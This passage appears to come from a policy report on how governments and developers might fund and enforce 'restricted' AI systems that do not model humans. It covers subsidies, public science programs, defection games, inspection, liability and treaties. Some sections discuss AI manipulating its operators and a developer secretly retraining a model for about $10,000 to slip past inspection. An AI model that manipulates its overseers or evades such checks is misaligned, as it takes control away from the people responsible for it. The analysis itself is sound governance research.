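The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund paid companies an extra $3.50 for each early dose, bringing the total to $7. Each company's share of the fund equaled the share it agreed to supply of a target of 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each started with 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, which entitled them to $225 million each. That covered the extra $3.50 on about 64 million of the 300 million doses each would deliver.

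By the time the program ended in 2020, more than 150 million children had received the vaccine. Its use in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than that of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. But GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished developing their vaccines before the program began, so it mostly paid for factories and supply. The program is therefore weak evidence that a promise to buy can bring about an invention as far off as a broad restricted system.

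The design would also be hard to copy. To cover the $8.75 billion loss on 500 million jobs, a government would have to add $17.50 to each $4.50 sale. With that subsidy, the developer could profitably pay customers to send it pointless jobs. Vaccine makers could not do this, because health ministries ordered the doses and paid part of the price. A vaccine also stays useful for decades, whereas a ten-year promise to buy AI would need some way to raise the required quality every year.

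The US government started Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get COVID-19 vaccines quickly, and used it to fund development and manufacturing and to order doses in advance. It committed about $18 billion by the end of the year, and backed six vaccines because nobody knew which would work. Moderna got nearly $1 billion for development and trials, then a $1.5 billion order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no American development money, but had a $1.95 billion order that depended on regulators authorizing its vaccine. The government also paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, knowing that it might have to throw the doses away. American regulators authorized two of the six vaccines in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, but never authorized the other two.

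Operation Warp Speed spent on the scale a restricted system would need, and it worked. But it had an obvious emergency and an agreed test of success, and a restricted system has neither. The government would also have to keep paying after the first success, because the funding gap would return with each new model.

### The Genesis Mission

Aguirre's call for a national program of AI for science has a partial answer in the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it and hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reported the first large awards, which included money for a scientific cloud-computing service and a group of laboratories developing AI models. A second round offered about $294 million to research teams, and the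 Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named nearly 300 winning projects in July. Twelve larger awards worth $159 million followed in October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

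Much of this would suit a restricted system. One October project will make a database of RNA structures five times larger, and others will simulate a fusion machine, design enzymes and develop microchips that survive radiation. But the department's announcements don't require any limit on modeling humans. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, counts at least 24 organizations that have signed agreements with the department, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The department expects members of its consortium to contribute resources such as computing power or AI tokens, so its scientists will probably use a lot of general AI. IFP also finds that off-the-shelf language models won't be enough and that many of the program's 26 challenges need purpose-built models. Genesis therefore pays for general AI that models humans as well as some narrow AI that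 happens not to.

Most of the money comes from the department's ordinary budget. For 2027 the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing that would support Genesis. Before the July awards, IFP reported that the House had signaled it would not provide the extra money. The administration's request would also cut the Office of Science, which pays for much of the program, by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

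### Programs in Europe, Britain and Canada

European programs are smaller. In November 2025 the European Commission launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot that pools computing power, data and training for scientists who use AI. The same month, Britain published a strategy for AI in science, backed by up to £137 million. Britain is also putting up to £8 million into OpenBind, a project that measures how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Narrow models could learn from OpenBind's data much as AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank. None of these programs requires the AI it supports to avoid modeling humans.

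Public computing schemes don't either. America's National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing time, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have offered access to their models through it. The National Science Foundation, which leads the scheme, considers it complementary to Genesis, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI, has about 5,400 chips. Renting that many at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $120 million a year, or about 1 percent of the $10 billion a year that a frontier developer spends. A restricted developer with the whole machine to itself could train perhaps ten models as large as Evo 2, the genome model.

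Some public money goes directly to general AI. The Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024) describes support for computing at Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Canada has also joined a British project on keeping AI responsive to human oversight, which offers grants of up to C$1.8 million, computing time and venture capital from private investors (Government of Canada, 2025). A restricted system would suit that project poorly because so much of the research concerns people.

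### ARIA's canceled award

In early 2024 ARIA, a British government agency that funds risky research, published a plan for a program called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, who directed the program, wanted powerful AI to work only through a mathematical "gatekeeper". People would write down what counted as safe in an electricity grid, for example. An AI would propose a way to run the grid, with evidence that the proposal met those requirements, and the gatekeeper would check the evidence before anyone used the proposal. The £59 million program had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications.

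ARIA planned to give £18 million for the machine-learning part to a nonprofit, which would develop the AI under strict governance and security rules, as Ammann describes. It first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams, because he now expected general models to provide many of the necessary abilities by default. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 28, 2025), he recalls that the agency's technology chief replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

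The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had taken over as director, Dalrymple had become an adviser, and ARIA had dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. It let the existing projects finish, including one on supply chains for medicines. Ammann explains that the original plan allowed for developers not making high-risk AI openly available, which would have made safer access through a gatekeeper valuable. Instead, general models advanced faster than expected and developers released them. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. Teams use AI to build software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and a separate team attacks that software.

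ARIA cared a great deal about safety, but it gave up on specialized AI because it expected general AI to do the job. The sponsor of a restricted system would face the same temptation every year. The comparison is limited, since ARIA never planned to bar its AI from modeling humans, and £18 million is less than a frontier developer spends in a day and a half. The sponsor would also have a better reason to resist than ARIA did. ARIA wanted an ability, and it made little difference who supplied it, whereas the sponsor would be paying for the absence of human models, which a general assistant can't offer however capable it becomes.

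ARIA's new plan may even help developers of general-purpose AI. The agency will release its tools for free, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use them to train models that are better at proofs.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, has had more success with governments. It started in June 2025 with $30 million, and *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that its funding had passed $35 million by August. Its backers include the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk. LawZero (2026) announced in September 2026 that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (about US$215 million). It will open a Berlin office and expand computing capacity in Canada with two local data-center companies, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million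 backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

Besides safety, the Canadian and German governments wanted to depend less on foreign technology. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation under an agreement with that aim. A restricted system might win support for the same reason, especially in countries with no frontier developer of their own.

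Scientist AI is not a restricted system, though. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. During training, LawZero would label most text as a particular person's claim, so that the AI learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. LawZero would never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers, which should give it no reason to manipulate anyone. But in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) intend the predictor to model other agents' planning and deception. It needs to do this because LawZero's first product is likely to be a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI, and many harmful actions work by fooling people.

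Kumar and Garrabrant would probably still worry about such a system. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but their proof depends on assumptions about how training works. It also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor. For example, someone who wanted to deceive a colleague could ask it which lie the colleague was most likely to believe.

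LawZero could still help build a restricted system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests having a broad AI without goals write training data for narrow AIs that would lack expertise in persuasion and hacking. That might get around the shortage of scientific text free of information about people, provided the broad AI didn't leave traces of its knowledge of people in what it wrote.

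LawZero doesn't yet know what it will sell. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that it had about 40 employees in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, said that if everyone else's AI became safe and nobody bought LawZero's product as a result, the staff would still celebrate. Few investors would share that attitude, which is a good reason for a project like this to rely on grants.

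### How far the budgets would go

A restricted system that tried to keep up with general assistants would have a funding gap of at least $5 billion a year in the break-even example, and up to $10 billion if prices fell far enough. The table compares public programs with the lower figure, as if each program spent all its money in one year.

| Program | Amount | Share of a $5 billion gap |
|---|---|---|
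| ARIA's canceled award | $24 million | 0.5% |
| Canadian and German support for LawZero | Up to $215 million | 4% |
| Genesis Mission, first two rounds | $614 million | 12% |
| CERN, yearly budget | About $1.6 billion | 32% |
| US Office of Science, 2026 | $8.2 billion | 165% |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | About $18 billion | 360% |

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, is among the largest scientific collaborations in the world, and about 25 member countries share most of its costs. Closing the gap would take about three times CERN's budget. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion over more than two decades, about as much as one frontier developer spends on its models in a year.

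Rich countries could afford this. The US government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development, so $5 billion would be 2.5 percent of it. But no government has put anything close to $5 billion into a single scientific AI.

Narrow models are much cheaper. Fifty might cost $1.5 billion in all. If their developer earned $500 million from customers, a government would need to add $1 billion, less than CERN's yearly budget. Existing grants are the right size for individual models. The 12 larger Genesis awards average about $13 million, slightly more than the estimated cost of Evo 2's final training run.

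### Bad choices, lapsed budgets and dangerous results

Governments have backed the wrong kind of AI before. Japan spent about $400 million over the decade from 1982 on its Fifth Generation project, which built computers designed for logical reasoning. Ordinary computers became faster and cheaper, and few customers wanted the special ones. A restricted AI system could easily be overtaken by unrestricted ones in the same way and find few customers.

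Politics can also spread money too thinly. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the administration compared Genesis, had one goal, while Genesis has 26, and that members of Congress may resist a program that leaves out their states. Paying in stages would limit the waste. A government could give five teams $20 million each to build small restricted models, then keep funding only the teams whose models proved useful for science. ARIA's decision shows that a public agency can stop before the expensive stage, though ARIA gives its directors unusual freedom to change course.

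That freedom makes public money risky to depend on. In 1993 Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. The Biden administration's plan for AI in science never got past the planning stage. CERN's funding is more secure because a treaty commits its members to contribute according to their national incomes. The World Bank protected the vaccine commitment by guaranteeing payment even if a donor was late. A restricted system would need similar protection, because a model that misses two years of funding may be too far behind to be worth reviving.

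Governments may also want technology that makes the world more dangerous. Hubinger worried that a STEM AI would speed up technology without making AI easier to align, and IFP's summary of the Genesis challenges includes deploying more and better nuclear weapons. A public funder could limit its system to medicine and clean energy, but defense agencies might be most willing to pay for an AI less able to manipulate its operators.

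General assistants would also get some of the benefit, because OpenAI and Anthropic can train on the RNA database if it becomes public. A government could reserve such data for restricted systems to give them an advantage, but researchers using other kinds of AI would then lose access to data that might have helped them find new medicines.

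## Mandates, agreements and the incentive to break them

A subsidy would keep a restricted system on the market alongside general assistants. Governments could also ban general assistants, or developers could agree to stop selling them. By the earlier estimates, such an agreement would cost developers at least 40 percent of their revenue, so each would be tempted to *defect*, or break the agreement while the others kept it.

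### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers decide each year whether to sell only restricted systems (restrain) or general assistants as well (defect). The table gives one developer's yearly payoff in billions of dollars, after subtracting the losses it expects from accidents. The figures are invented.

| | The other restrains | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | 1 |
| Defect | 10 | 3 |

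If the game lasts one year, a developer earns more by defecting whatever the other does: 10 instead of 6 if the other keeps the agreement, and 3 instead of 1 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and earn 3, though each would have earned 6 if both had kept the agreement.

The game assumes that developers do better when both show restraint than when both defect. Because human-facing work is so profitable, this would be true only if they expected to lose a great deal from accidents or price wars. A developer that thinks accidents are unlikely, or that other people will bear most of the damage, has no reason to want an agreement.

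Restraint is easier to sustain if the game repeats. Suppose each developer restrains until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let *w* be the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. Permanent restraint is worth 6/(1 − *w*). Defecting brings in 10 this year and 3 in every later year, which is worth 10 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 3) ≈ 0.57

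At an interest rate of 10 percent, *w* is 0.91, which is more than high enough. But *w* must also reflect the chance that the agreement won't matter next year, perhaps because somebody invents a different kind of AI. If that chance is 12 percent, *w* falls to 0.80. The agreement then survives if developers discover a defection within two years (0.80² = 0.64), but not if it takes them three (0.80³ = 0.51).

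In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also find that companies cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly. But they point out that very rapid progress would make these dealings more like a one-time interaction. A developer that expected defection to give it a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't worry about how its rivals might respond later.

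### More companies, fines and free models

Defection becomes more tempting as more companies comply. In the two-developer game, a developer gains 4 by defecting if the other restrains, but only 2 if the other defects. Suppose human-facing work is worth $30 billion a year, as in the earlier break-even example, and is split equally among whichever of five developers sell general assistants. A developer that starts selling them gains $6 billion a year if the other four already do, $15 billion if only one does, and the whole $30 billion if none does.

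This makes small fines ineffective. Suppose a government fines defectors, and the expected fine (its size multiplied by the chance of catching the defector) is $3 billion. A developer still earns more by defecting if its rival restrains itself ($7 billion instead of $6 billion), but now earns more by restraining itself if its rival defects ($1 billion instead of nothing). As a result, one company obeys the law while the other pays the fines and takes the market. For both to restrain themselves, the expected fine has to exceed $4 billion, so a government that catches one violation in ten would have to set the fine above $40 billion.

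Somebody also has to impose the penalties. Askell and colleagues compare the self-policing programs of the American nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear program has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can punish companies.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, model a race that only one team can win. Each of *n* teams has a skill level between 0 and *μ*, set at random, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

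*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams but only lowers it to 60 percent with five.

Teams that know each other's skill take more risks, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. With two teams and the same values of *μ* and *e*, this knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent. An agreement needs inspections to catch defectors, but inspections could add to the risk by revealing how skilled each developer is. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a developer had complied, not how good its AI was.

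New companies would also weaken an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a coordinated pause becomes harder as more groups become able to build frontier AI. Keeping up with today's leaders costs roughly $10 billion a year, but if the leaders stopped selling general assistants, a newcomer could succeed with a much cheaper one. If this lowered the payoff from mutual restraint from 6 to 4 and left the other payoffs unchanged, developers would need a *w* of at least 0.86. If it lowered the payoff to 3, they would gain nothing from restraint, however patient they were.

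Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cause a similar problem, but there may be no company left to punish, and no agreement could recall the copies people already have. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Free models would make defection less profitable, since a defector would have to compete with them, but they would also make restraint less useful, since accidents would continue. If they cut the lone defector's payoff to 7 and the payoff from mutual restraint to 4, the required *w* would be 0.75.

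### Checking that an AI has no human model

Rivals have to notice defection before they can respond to it. They would easily notice a company that openly sold a general assistant, but it would be much harder to tell whether a system sold as restricted really had no human model, because such models are internal and no accepted test can rule them out. A developer might even break the agreement by accident, since ordinary scientific text contains so many traces of people. Askell and colleagues warn that companies can defect unintentionally, and that a vague agreement gives the others no clear violation to respond to.

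Anthropic has had similar difficulty testing its own models. Its safety policy required stronger safeguards once a model passed certain levels of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. An outside inspector looking for any representation of human minds would have a harder job, because Anthropic had full access to its models and was looking for a fairly specific ability.

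An inspection result could soon be out of date, because a developer could retrain the system after it passed. By the earlier formula for training, retraining a system with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of conversation would take 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 4,200 hours on one modern AI chip. At $2.50 an hour, that costs around $10,000. Nobody knows whether so little text would turn a restricted system into a good general assistant, but a cheater could afford to try many times, and so could anyone who stole the system.

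### Rules on data, uses and computing power

A law could avoid some of these problems by regulating something easier to observe than a human model.

| What the law regulates | What inspectors check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records of what went into training | Traces of people in technical text, and later retraining |
| Uses | What companies sell | Human models inside AI sold for permitted uses |
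| Computing power | How many chips ran, and for how long | What the AI learned |

A rule on data comes closest to the actual restriction. Aguirre describes enforcing it through *attested training*, in which chips with built-in secret keys produce proof that a particular model came from particular code and data. Inspectors would still have to decide which data were acceptable and watch for text written by other AI. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. If a restricted developer did this with a general assistant's answers, even answers about chemistry, some of the assistant's knowledge about people might carry over.

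Rules on uses are the easiest to enforce, since an investigator can pose as a customer. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests laws against AI that impersonates people and regulation of AI that manipulates them. A broader law could ban companies from selling AI for customer service, personal advice or management. That would help a restricted developer compete, because its rivals could no longer pay for training with income from human-facing work. But the rivals' AI would still have models of humans and could still manipulate its operators. Voters would probably dislike losing popular products, and the courts would have to decide whether a coding tool that guesses what its user wants counts as human-facing.

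Governments can measure computing power well, but they can't tell from a count of operations whether a model was trained for chemistry or persuasion. Aguirre proposes starting with a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training and running a model. Aguirre expects some developers under such a cap to use perhaps half of their allowance for general training and the rest for a specialty, which would produce general assistants that were especially good at science. A low enough cap could also hurt restricted systems. The 40-billion-parameter genome model Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a limit of 10²⁴ without exceptions would ban it while allowing a smaller chatbot.

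Caps on computation also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation image-recognition systems needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for language models, then five years from now a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes about 10²⁶ today.

### Liability

Aguirre's other main proposal would leave more of the decision to developers. Anyone who built or ran a highly autonomous, general and capable AI would be under *strict liability*, meaning they would have to pay for the harm it did even if they had been careful. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, and the companies would divide the bill among themselves. Developers of weak, narrow or passive AI could apply for a *safe harbor*, under which victims would have to prove fault in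 the usual way.

In the two-developer game, suppose a general assistant does $5 billion of expected harm a year to people outside the company. If its developer has to pay for that harm, the payoff for defecting falls from 10 to 5 when the other developer restrains itself, and from 3 to −2 when the other defects. Restraint then pays more than defection in both cases. To hold the developer liable, a court would have to establish only that the assistant caused harm, not that it contains a model of humans.

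Liability works least well for the disasters that safety researchers worry about most. If an AI has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion a year. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so it has reason to act as if the expected harm were only $10 billion. Aguirre would therefore add criminal penalties for executives in some cases and let judges halt dangerous projects before they caused harm. Manipulation is also hard to prove, because a person whom an AI has talked into a bad decision may believe the decision was their own.

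A restricted system wouldn't automatically get the safe harbor. A protein model would, because it is narrow, but a STEM AI that worked independently across all the sciences might have all three dangerous properties. Its developer could still apply by showing that the system was safe and controllable in other ways. If the developer could prove that the system didn't model humans, that would be a good argument.

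### A treaty to stop new frontier models

A national law would leave foreign developers free to sell general assistants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. The paper presenting it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

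Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Member countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones and keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored buildings. The treaty would also forbid some research into better training methods. They think it would work if countries adopted it now, but admit that the political will doesn't exist.

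The treaty would let people keep using today's AI, so a restricted system would still have to compete with general assistants. But those assistants would mostly stop improving, so a sponsor could pay for a good restricted system once instead of every year to keep up. The treaty wouldn't prevent the cheating described above, since the $10,000 retraining run takes fewer than 10²² operations and needs no approval.

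### What developers have given up so far

In October 2026 Moonshot voluntarily removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed it from both the training text and the trial-and-error exercises but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33 percent.

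Moonshot therefore gave up about a tenth of the new model's hacking ability and still released a model much better at hacking than its last one. Hacking depends on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, just as a restricted developer would want to keep scientific text that also teaches an AI about people. The reduction also cost Moonshot little revenue, because few paying customers need a model for cyberattacks. It may not have been entirely voluntary, since about a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware.

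Anthropic made a more expensive promise in 2023. In the first version of its safety policy, it committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead."

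Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues more fully that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The policy replaces the old promise with conditional ones. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet done the same. This resembles the strategy in the repeated game, where each developer holds back as long as the other does. But it depends on good evidence about competitors, which is hard to get.

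Breaking a promise also makes later ones less believable. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. An agreement to give up general assistants would require much more trust than a pause, because it would end most revenue rather than just delay it.

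Since then, AI companies have become more willing to talk about slowing down together. In June, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Buntz 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). On September 12, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's October share prospectus, the S-1, to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it and will slow development only if the whole industry does.

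In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of them would bar AI from modeling humans. The AI companies involved are discussing how fast to build general assistants, not whether to build them.

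### Antitrust law

Antitrust law might prevent companies from making an agreement even if they wanted one. On September 18, six days after the laboratories endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to give companies guidance.

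An agreement to stop selling general assistants would be riskier than public statements urging caution, because competitors would be jointly withdrawing a product that customers want. Safety might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court said that Congress, not the engineers, had to decide whether competition was harmful.

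Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. In the two-developer game, if each company expected to pay $3 billion a year in damages for agreeing to restraint, mutual restraint would be worth only $3 billion a year to each, the same as mutual defection. Companies can avoid this risk by asking for a law that requires restraint, since American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together. A mandate is therefore more realistic in the United States than a private agreement.

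The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, combines elements of a mandate and an agreement because its commitments are voluntary but the government sets deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors might eventually help check compliance with a restriction on modeling humans, but the companies haven't agreed to one.

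### Why the Montreal Protocol was easier

Countries have sometimes agreed to give up a profitable technology and then done so. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They later tightened the limits into a ban, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

CFCs are much easier to check for than models of humans. A laboratory can identify CFCs in a sample, and monitoring stations can detect them in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

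The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners, so defection became less attractive. With an agreement on general assistants, defection would become more attractive as more countries joined. Governments might copy the protocol's trade restrictions by blocking sales of AI chips to countries outside an agreement, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

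It would be harder to keep the costs of complying as low for AI as they were for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, got only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and could sell substitutes to the same customers. Refrigerators without CFCs worked about as well as the old ones, but a company that replaced its general assistant with a restricted system would have to hire people to answer customer complaints.
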